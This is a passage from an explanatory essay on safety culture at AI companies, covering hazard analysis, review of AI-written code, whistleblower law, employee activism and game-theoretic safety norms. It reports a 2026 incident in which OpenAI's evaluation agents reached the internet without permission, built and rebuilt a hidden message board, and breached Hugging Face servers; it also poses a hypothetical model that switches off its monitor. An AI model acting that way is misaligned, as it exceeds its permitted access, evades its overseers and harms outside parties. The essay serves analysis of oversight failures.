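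Status also hindered safety work. Some engineers withheld details from a safety team they didn't consider "technical enough", and one team usually left its designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

Interviewees also described incentives that helped. One had worked at a company where employees could report a possible failure and receive a bonus if it later happened. This gives engineers a reason to write down worries that might otherwise bring them only extra work. But as the interviewee described it, the rule would pay nothing for a warning that led colleagues to fix the fault in time. Paying for any well-argued report would solve that problem but could attract weak reports. Other interviewees credited companies that prioritized measures of success beyond sales. Martelaro and colleagues have no figures on whether either incentive prevented failures.

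One consultant complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer recruits. Recruits' expectations can apparently get a company to start this work, but managers may not act on the results.

### Tracing a hazard through an organisation

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) examined whether System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an established form of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson helped to develop, could work for AI. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as a patient's death, and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst next draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information they get back, then asks how each decision could be dangerous if made wrongly, too late or not at all, and what might cause that.

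The researchers applied the method to a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the sepsis model they relied mainly on a published paper and conversations with its developers. They met two insulin researchers monthly for eight months, and for the image generators they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

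The sepsis model shows why testing a model by itself is not enough. Even if the model passed an accuracy test, a baby could die because a doctor misread an alarm or trusted it too much. Finding that hazard requires studying the model and the doctor together.

The analysis of the image generators identified 22 ways that decisions about training data could go wrong. In several, the team in charge of ethical and legal requirements delivers them late or not at all. In one scenario, that team is overloaded with reviews and misses its deadline, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. Some scenarios arise because everyone assumes that the product's schedule takes precedence. If the reviewers could hold up a launch, as SUBSAFE's safety office can, the same overload would delay the product, giving managers a commercial reason to hire more reviewers.

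These scenarios are possibilities the researchers worked out, so they do not show how often such things happen. One person led the analysis, and another might have produced a different list. Each part of the image-generator analysis took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and workshop, while developing a model can take months. That weakens the complaint that hazard analysis is too slow for AI teams, although an analyst still needs training and access to decision-makers.

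### Reviewing code that AI wrote

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so engineers increasingly direct models and review what they produce. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain et al., 2026) examines how this affects engineers' attention to security. The researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers with one to five years' experience, then watched 14 of them complete programming tasks with an AI assistant. The instructions did not mention security, but each task gave the engineers a reason to think about it.

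None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, though they had just discussed it in the interview. Only two caught problems the task had not pointed out. One was adding a way for users to update their profiles and immediately noticed that the assistant's code accepted whatever user number came with a request, which would have let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other fixed the fault in his task and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack he had not considered.

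An engineer writing code by hand decides at each step what the program should trust, while a reviewer of AI-written code sees all those decisions at once, in code that already seems to work, and often under a deadline. Several participants described workplaces where pressure to ship discouraged careful review. One said executives were pushing AI-written code without understanding its weaknesses, and another admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools". Some had invented their own precautions, such as restricting which files an assistant could change, but their employers had not made these standard practice.

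The sessions may exaggerate the problem, since nothing was at stake. One participant was satisfied with code that he said he would not accept in his job. The assistant also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, and newer ones may add more protection without being asked. Bappy and colleagues found that experience did not reliably predict who caught the flaws, but only two of the 14 participants succeeded, so the study could hardly have detected such an effect. Their clearest finding is that engineers who know about a danger may still not ask for protection against it. Companies could reduce that gap with little effort by making the second engineer's closing question a routine part of every task.

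### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The model's agents (copies of it working on separate tasks) ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

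OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI and from reports by Axios, CyberScoop and Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
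| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service | The security team opened an incident and repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
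| 19–21 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the runs, linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day |

By early July, at least two groups at OpenAI knew about the message board, but the leaders handling the outage did not. They treated the outage as a security fault. The repair happened to erase the board, and by 8 July the agents had built another. The intrusion into Hugging Face began within days.

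Thiokol's engineers told their managers about the danger and lost the argument, whereas at OpenAI the warning from May apparently never reached the people deciding whether to restart. A right to veto the restart would have helped little, because leaders saw no reason to use it. The on-call staff in June did know about the board and could evidently have stopped the evaluation, but they judged it unnecessary. If nobody had told them what the other team saw in May, many colleagues in their position might have made the same choice, and the main fault would be in how information moved through the company.

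OpenAI was already using software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had improved the software using lessons from the incident.

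The evaluations also lacked safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT setup cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. A company has a commercial reason to protect paying customers and a weaker one to protect outsiders from an internal experiment. That may help explain why the evaluations had fewer safeguards, although OpenAI does not say so. Its account does not mention a launch deadline, so the incident is weak evidence that commercial pressure caused the missed warnings.

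OpenAI responded by locking away the research model and pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, for the latest models it intended to release. It also moved staff to security and alignment work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI also said it was clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now requires the reasoning checks for all training and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in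 the incident.

These are sensible changes, but OpenAI announced them soon after the incident, while attorneys general in several US states were taking an interest. They will be harder to maintain once a competitor is ahead and the memory has faded, as it did in the SUBSAFE programme.

### Lessons from older disasters

Kroll and colleagues list six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned. One is that organisations underestimate danger when knowledge of it is scattered among teams. They cite the Challenger disaster as the classic example, and OpenAI's missed warnings fit the same pattern.

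They also warn that organisations suppress or explain away bad news when it threatens growth. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bond holdings. In response, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. An AI company could make the same mistake by adjusting a safety test until a worrying result disappears.

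The Boeing 737 MAX supports another of their lessons, that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it would be safe in the new airliner. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. AI developers risk a similar error when they treat a model's good test scores as proof that a product built on it is safe.

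The evidence for their warning about constant rushing is more mixed. They cite the Scorpion, whose maintenance the Navy had cut short, but Sullivan's testimony points to other causes. Their other main example is Chernobyl, where operators delayed a safety test into the night so the reactor could keep powering factories. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous conditions had become.

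Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power among the typical signs of trouble in AI companies, though they do not survey how common such reviews are. They question the use of a safety test if leaders routinely launch products that fail it. Appointing an official critic is unlikely to help on its own. In the experiments they cite, assigned devil's advocates had limited effects when others saw the dissent as a formality. Critics need access to information and protection from retaliation, and the company must agree in advance which concerns will be decisive, as it would with an error budget.

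### What outsiders can see

Before 2026, much of the public evidence about OpenAI's culture came from people who had left. Several prominent insiders quit in the months before late May 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its principles, and Fortune (2024) described it as apparently close to civil war. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that by August, nearly half the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) had left. Futurism reported that the company had also compressed its safety testing of GPT-4o, a model it released that May, and quoted an insider in the headline as saying "We basically failed at the process."

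Staff departures are hard to interpret. People who leave in anger may give a one-sided account, and those who stay may keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares. Losing its most worried engineers can also change a company's culture, because fewer people are left to object next time, while the engineers' new employers may benefit. Kroll and colleagues note that leading AI experts can choose where to work and do leave companies that seem unserious about safety.

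Published policies have the opposite bias, since companies write them to reassure. One such policy is a safety framework, which states the risks a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. After the Hugging Face breach, experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models might have crossed into a risk category for which the company's safety framework required a temporary pause in development. OpenAI later paused some training. But outsiders reading the framework in June could not have known how the company would interpret it under pressure, or that on-call staff would let an evaluation continue after an alert.

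Outside comparisons of companies' safety management have to rely heavily on such documents, which can show whether a company has set thresholds, named someone to enforce them and published its test results. A company that has done none of this deserves a low mark, but even a company with all three in place may still ignore its rules in practice. Kroll and colleagues warn that a lot of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none.

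*The OpenAI Files*, which two watchdog groups published in 2025, draws on legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts. It was billed as the "most comprehensive collection to date" of concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture (Fortune, 2025). The collection can show that problems occurred, but not how common they were, because its compilers were looking for problems.

Incident reports are more revealing than published policies because they describe what staff actually did. OpenAI disclosed failures in its report that no policy would have shown, although the company chose what to include. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own findings.

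Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI, so it is a poor basis for ranking companies. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A company that investigates its failures and publishes the results can look more dangerous than one that does neither. If customers or regulators punish companies for disclosing incidents, companies will have the same reason to hide them that pilots had before regulators protected pilots' reports.

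### Do methods from aviation and hospitals transfer?

Kroll and colleagues think that AI developers can learn much from older industries. They reject the view, which they attribute to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI is so new that safety methods must start from scratch. They argue that software can already behave in surprising ways, and that good organisation still helps to manage it. Their main example is the engineering discipline behind Google's error budgets, which has made very large, constantly changing computer systems reliable. Under this system, senior managers can often override a freeze on new releases, but they must then face a formal review.

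The example only partly supports the case made by Kroll and colleagues, because Google loses money when its services fail and so already has a commercial reason to keep them reliable. They acknowledge this, and add that where safety conflicts with a company's short-term and long-term interests, pressure for safety must come from outside, for instance from regulation.

The engineers Martelaro and colleagues interviewed gave practical reasons to doubt that traditional hazard analysis works well for machine learning. The method involves dividing a system into parts and examining how each could fail, but engineers often cannot divide a machine-learning model into meaningful parts. The model's behaviour is also probabilistic, and no one can test it in every situation where it will be used.

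Rismani and colleagues take a position between the two. They found that all four steps of their method worked for AI but had to be adapted. The same AI tool may only advise doctors in one hospital but effectively control their decisions in another that requires staff to follow it. Existing safeguards can also stop fitting when retraining gives a model new abilities or people put it to new uses, whereas traditional analysis usually assumes that a system's abilities are fixed. None of the three case studies involved agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, so the method still needs to be tested on the most worrying systems.

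The Hugging Face incident suggests which safety practices from other industries transfer to AI companies. A warning failed to reach the right leaders, and staff kept working after an alert. Aviation accident investigators would recognize both failures, and established remedies such as independent reporting channels and automatic stop rules address them directly. The hazard itself was less familiar. Unlike a faulty mechanical part, OpenAI's agents repeatedly found new routes past their restrictions and shared them with one another. Engineers who add a second barrier against a faulty part can usually estimate how much safer it makes the system. That estimate is much harder to make when an agent searches for weaknesses in both barriers.

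AI developers have one advantage over most older industries. Models leave detailed records of their actions and often of their reasoning, so a company can look for near misses without waiting for someone to report them. OpenAI's investigators used such records to reconstruct what the agents had done. But a company still has to run the checks and give somebody the authority to act on what they find.

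A practice can lose much of its effect even between similar workplaces, as the surgical checklist apparently did in Ontario. An AI company that copies the checklist, the review meeting or the stop rule therefore cannot assume it will get the same results. To find out, it would need someone with no stake in the launch to count its incidents and near misses before and after the change.

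## Can employees change what their company rewards?

A stop rule lasts only as long as managers are willing to keep it. Employees who want more caution can also pressure managers by making reckless choices harm the company more than they benefit it.

In the two-company game, suppose A's staff threaten to resign and protest if A rushes, which would lower A's payoff by 3. A now gets 5 from rushing and 6 from care against a careful rival, and 0 from rushing and 2 from care against one that rushes. So A will be careful whatever B does. But B's staff have made no such threat, so B rushes and gets 8 while A gets 2. If the staff of both companies make the threat, both companies are careful and get 6 each. Employees can change their own employer's behaviour without help, but they need allies at rival companies to keep a less careful company from taking the lead.

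### What gives employees power, and what weakens it

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and their pay shows how badly companies want them. They also see problems long before outsiders do. The public has reason to listen to their warnings, because these employees understand the technology and often stand to lose money by criticising it.

OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, but they did not demand more caution from the company. Altman was back within five days. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Loyalty to Altman may have mattered too, but the episode suggests that employees with large shareholdings will act together most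 readily when the company's growth is in their interest.

Shares also make it expensive to leave or speak out. In a private company, management usually controls when staff can sell, so employees who criticize the company may worry about missing the next sale. Once the company is listed on a stock market, employees can eventually sell without permission, but they can also see every day what a slowdown might cost them.

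Confidentiality agreements stop employees from sharing much of what they know outside the company, and anyone who breaks one risks being fired and sued. Engineers may also be easier to replace than they were in 2023, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, although the senior researchers who direct the work are still scarce.

### Raising a concern inside the company

Telling a manager is the quickest way to get a fault fixed, and it lets an engineer share confidential evidence. It works best when the people in charge are unaware of the problem. At OpenAI in mid-2026, the leaders who restarted the evaluations apparently had not heard what another team had seen in May, so a report that reached them might have prevented the breach of Hugging Face.

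California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, tries to ensure that such reports reach company leaders. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must give staff who work on catastrophic risks a way to report them anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief its officers and directors on these reports at least every quarter. This should stop middle managers from burying reports, but directors can still choose not to act on them.

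An internal report is less useful when management already knows about the danger and has decided to accept it. Management may then see the employee as an obstacle. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company denied any connection and said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she rejects. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is itself a signal to everyone still at the company.

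### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million. After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise.

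The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In a passage The Hill quoted, they complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies to drop bans on risk-related criticism, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and accept public disclosure if other channels failed.

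Newspaper coverage led OpenAI to change its exit terms before the letter appeared, so the letter deserves little credit for that. Ending those terms did nothing for current employees, who could still lose their jobs for speaking out. The letter's requests had a slower effect through SB 53, which required anonymous internal reporting and protected some disclosures to government but did not protect employees who go public.

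### Reporting to the authorities

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. The "Right to Warn" signatories objected that many of the AI risks they feared were not yet illegal. Newer rules cover some of those risks. The table compares SB 53, the European Union's whistleblower directive and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators from both parties introduced in 2025.

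| | SB 53 (California) | EU directive | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | Employees and independent contractors |
| **Which disclosures** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026, and acts that defeat the purpose of those rules | AI-related breaches of federal law, poor responses to a substantial and specific public danger, and security gaps that could allow theft of AI technology |
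| **To whom** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |
| **Remedy** | A lawsuit, with court orders against retaliation and payment of legal fees | Compensation and temporary relief under each country's law | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit, with reinstatement and double back pay |

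SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The fired OpenAI executive's concerns about child safety would probably not have qualified.

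The EU directive is the only one of the three that protects some public disclosures. An employee can go to the press if an authority has failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger.

The federal bill had not passed by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand the existing proposals. The think tank IFP also wants Congress to include whistleblower protections in new transparency rules for automated AI research.

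### An engineer whose concern breaks no law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the software that a large frontier developer uses to train its models. She notices in the logs that the newest model has repeatedly switched off a program that monitors it. Her managers know, but they plan to let the model help train its successor. The plan breaks no law, and the company has followed its published safety framework.

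California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, so it does not help an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 does cover lawful dangers, but only if the person reporting them is responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains training software probably does not have that responsibility, so the company could fire her for going to the attorney general without breaching SB 53.

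A colleague on the safety team who saw the same logs would be in a better position. He would still need reasonable cause to believe the plan posed a specific and substantial danger. Logs of a model disabling its monitor might be enough, but a general feeling that the company is moving too fast probably would not. He could take the logs to his manager or the attorney general, but SB 53 would not protect him if he gave them to a journalist or posted them online.

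If the company fired him a month later, he would have to show that his report probably contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. This helps him because employers can nearly always offer some other reason for a dismissal.

An engineer in the company's Dublin office might rely on EU law instead. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and she could argue that the plan defeats the purpose of that rule. The company's lawyers might reply that the Act does not cover a model used only internally. The engineer in San Francisco probably could not rely on EU protection, because her employment falls under US law. The federal bill would protect her more than any current law, because it covers every employee and includes dangers that are not illegal.

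### Google and Project Maven

Employees who act together in public have less legal protection than a lone whistleblower who reports to the proper authority, but they are harder to dismiss quietly. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew its contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

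The employees got what they asked for partly because it cost Google little money. The contract was worth millions of dollars, while the company's yearly revenue was above $100 billion. Google was also competing for researchers who might have cared about the issue. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, so the protest affected Google's conduct far more than the military's capabilities.

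In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. By then it had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Employees had won a promise in 2018, but they could not stop managers from withdrawing it once rivals were winning military work and the protesters had moved on.

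### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. It also points out that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks only that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

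Such tools might include ways to verify that a rival has slowed down. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and wanting the tools ready does not commit them to believing that a slowdown is needed now. Some news reports missed this. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), for example, described them as urging the government to slow AI development.

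The distinction allowed people who disagreed about slowing down to sign the same text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

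The broad wording also drew criticism. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, called the statement decent "by the standards of 2024" but said it still understated the danger. He objected that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, when many signatories had far worse outcomes in mind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the criticism and largely shares Soares's view of the risk, but defends the vague wording as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

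### Who signed it

The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 on 2 August. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was notably absent.

Andrew Trask, whose tally thezvi reproduces, compared the early signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

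| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, since LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect staff list and include people who aren't involved in training models. It is also unclear why the other 96% of employees didn't sign. They may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the statement. Still, nearly one in ten Anthropic employees signed on the first day.

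Fear of the employer was probably a small factor at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Meta's staff faced a harder choice. Mark Zuckerberg, their chief executive, publicly attacked talk of AI doom and centralised regulation the same day, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), although Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement.

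In the Maven protest, Google's employees asked their employer to give up business, while the 2026 signatories asked the government to do something that two of their employers already supported. That made signing easier, but it also made the effort a weaker test of employee power. Its main contribution may have been to create what Schulman calls "common knowledge", because each company could now see that senior people at its rivals worried about the same thing. In the two-company game, that raises trust without changing the payoffs, so each company is still tempted to race until someone builds the tools.

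### What happened afterwards

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the statement on 4 August and called for mandatory rules, in remarks published by his office. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while still working there, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

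Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for pacing in an essay that borrowed the statement's title and linked to it. Employees probably made it easier for executives to speak, but nobody can say how much. Amodei gives two other reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Legislators were also pressing for action before the November elections. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that endorsing restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

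The companies' conduct changed less than their language. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic had the largest share of signatories, and its chief executive had called for a slower pace two months before, but it did not delay its next training run until the end of November.

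President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. On 29 September, however, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leading AI executives on the safety of frontier models. The accord is between the White House and American companies, so it falls well short of the international effort that the employees had requested.

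### Are employees the right people to decide?

The engineers are unelected and much better paid than the public. Most work in one corner of California, and many own shares in the companies they want the government to regulate. If the government slowed every developer at once, it might preserve the lead that the engineers' employers now hold. David Sacks, a former Trump official, raised that suspicion in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, their proposals were a bid for regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain.

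Karpf makes a similar objection to Amodei, who proposed pacing the AI race when his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. The objection also applies to an employee statement that Amodei signed and OpenAI helped word.

The objection to employee influence is strongest when employees use their power to impose an outcome, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and weaker when they supply information and leave the decision to others. The July statement asked an elected government to develop tools and gave employees no say in when to use them. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed it, argued that democratic processes should settle the pace of AI, and that voters and officials cannot do so without knowing what companies are training and using internally. Employees are currently among the few people who can provide that information.

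Their financial interests are mixed too. A slowdown might protect a leading company's position, but it could also reduce the growth that makes its shares valuable. Outsiders can learn more from how much someone risks by giving a warning. Signing a statement alongside the chief executive carries very little risk, whereas Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. Taking a risk like that is good evidence of sincerity, but the public still needs access to the facts behind a warning to judge whether it is correct.

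## Can AI companies hold each other to shared safety norms?

Employees who force one company to be careful may leave its rivals free to rush. The companies could solve that problem if each expected the others to be careful and could penalize those that weren't. This kind of expectation is a norm, and it can hold without any law if the same companies keep dealing with each other, each can see whether the others comply, and a company that breaks the norm loses more than it gains.

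### Playing the game repeatedly

In the two-company game, A and B chose once between care and speed, and each did better by choosing speed. Suppose they now choose every three months, with the same payoffs each time. Both follow the rule of choosing care until either company chooses speed, and choosing speed from then on.

Whether A keeps to the rule depends on how much it values the future. Let d be the value today of one point next period. If d is 0.9, a point next period is worth 0.9 now, and a point in the period after that is worth 0.81. By staying careful, A gets 6 every period, which is worth

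6 + 6d + 6d² + … = 6/(1 − d).

If A cheats, it gets 8 now, while B is still careful. B then turns fast too, and both get 3 in every later period. Cheating is therefore worth

8 + 3d/(1 − d).

Staying careful is at least as good as cheating when 6/(1 − d) ≥ 8 + 3d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 6 ≥ 8 − 5d, so d must be at least 0.4. A company that values next period's payoff at 40% or more of today's therefore does at least as well by staying careful. B's threat is believable because once B expects A to be fast, B does better by being fast too.

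Now suppose A can hide its cheating for four periods. It gets 8 four times before both companies drop to 3, so cheating is worth

8(1 + d + d² + d³) + 3d⁴/(1 − d).

The sum in brackets equals (1 − d⁴)/(1 − d). Comparing this with 6/(1 − d) and multiplying by 1 − d as before gives 6 ≥ 8 − 5d⁴. So d⁴ must be at least 0.4, which means d must be at least about 0.8. The same steps work for any delay.

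| Periods of profitable cheating | Lowest d at which care pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.89 |

Fast detection matters because it cuts the cheater's profits short and brings the punishment closer. It matters even more if the race might end soon, because a company convinced that the decisive breakthrough is near has little reason to protect its future relations with rivals. If there is a one-in-four chance each period that some company wins outright, even a perfectly patient company has a discount factor d of only 0.75. It then does better by being careful if rivals would discover cheating within three periods, but not if they would need four.

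Permanent punishment is also dangerous when companies can misread each other, since one false alarm would end cooperation forever. They could instead punish cheating by racing for one period and then returning to care. A cheater would gain 2 now and lose 3 next period, so the threat would deter cheating only if d were at least two-thirds. Either way, the companies punish each other by racing, which puts outsiders at risk. A penalty that made the cheater lose recruits, customers or insurance would be much safer for everyone else.

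### What can rivals see?

AI companies can see which models their rivals release, but usually not which ones they are training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would promise not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

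Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such limits would help but that companies could game them. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

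Computing power may be a better thing to watch. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that capping the capability share at 15% from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year.

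An audited figure every three months would reveal an open breach within about one period of the game. But a company could label capability research as safety work, and the auditor would need enough expertise and access to challenge the label. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree on.

### Safety frameworks since 2023

Safety frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to a shared norm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more joined later.

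By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty that had promised to do so had not. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development. xAI's had conditions only for halting a release, not development, although a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

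The frameworks also differ in ways that make them hard to enforce as a common norm. Companies set different thresholds and cover different dangers, and xAI describes measures that it "may utilize". All twelve companies reserve the right to update their frameworks, which is sensible in a fast-moving field but lets a company change an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it.

California and the European Union have since turned part of the norm into law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. California does not set the thresholds, so companies still decide much of what they promise.

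### How Anthropic changed its promise

From 2023, Anthropic built its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to use stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It introduced such safeguards in May 2025, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers.

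Anthropic also implied that it would stop if its safeguards could not keep up. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But the policy had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act. Many people still took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

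On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
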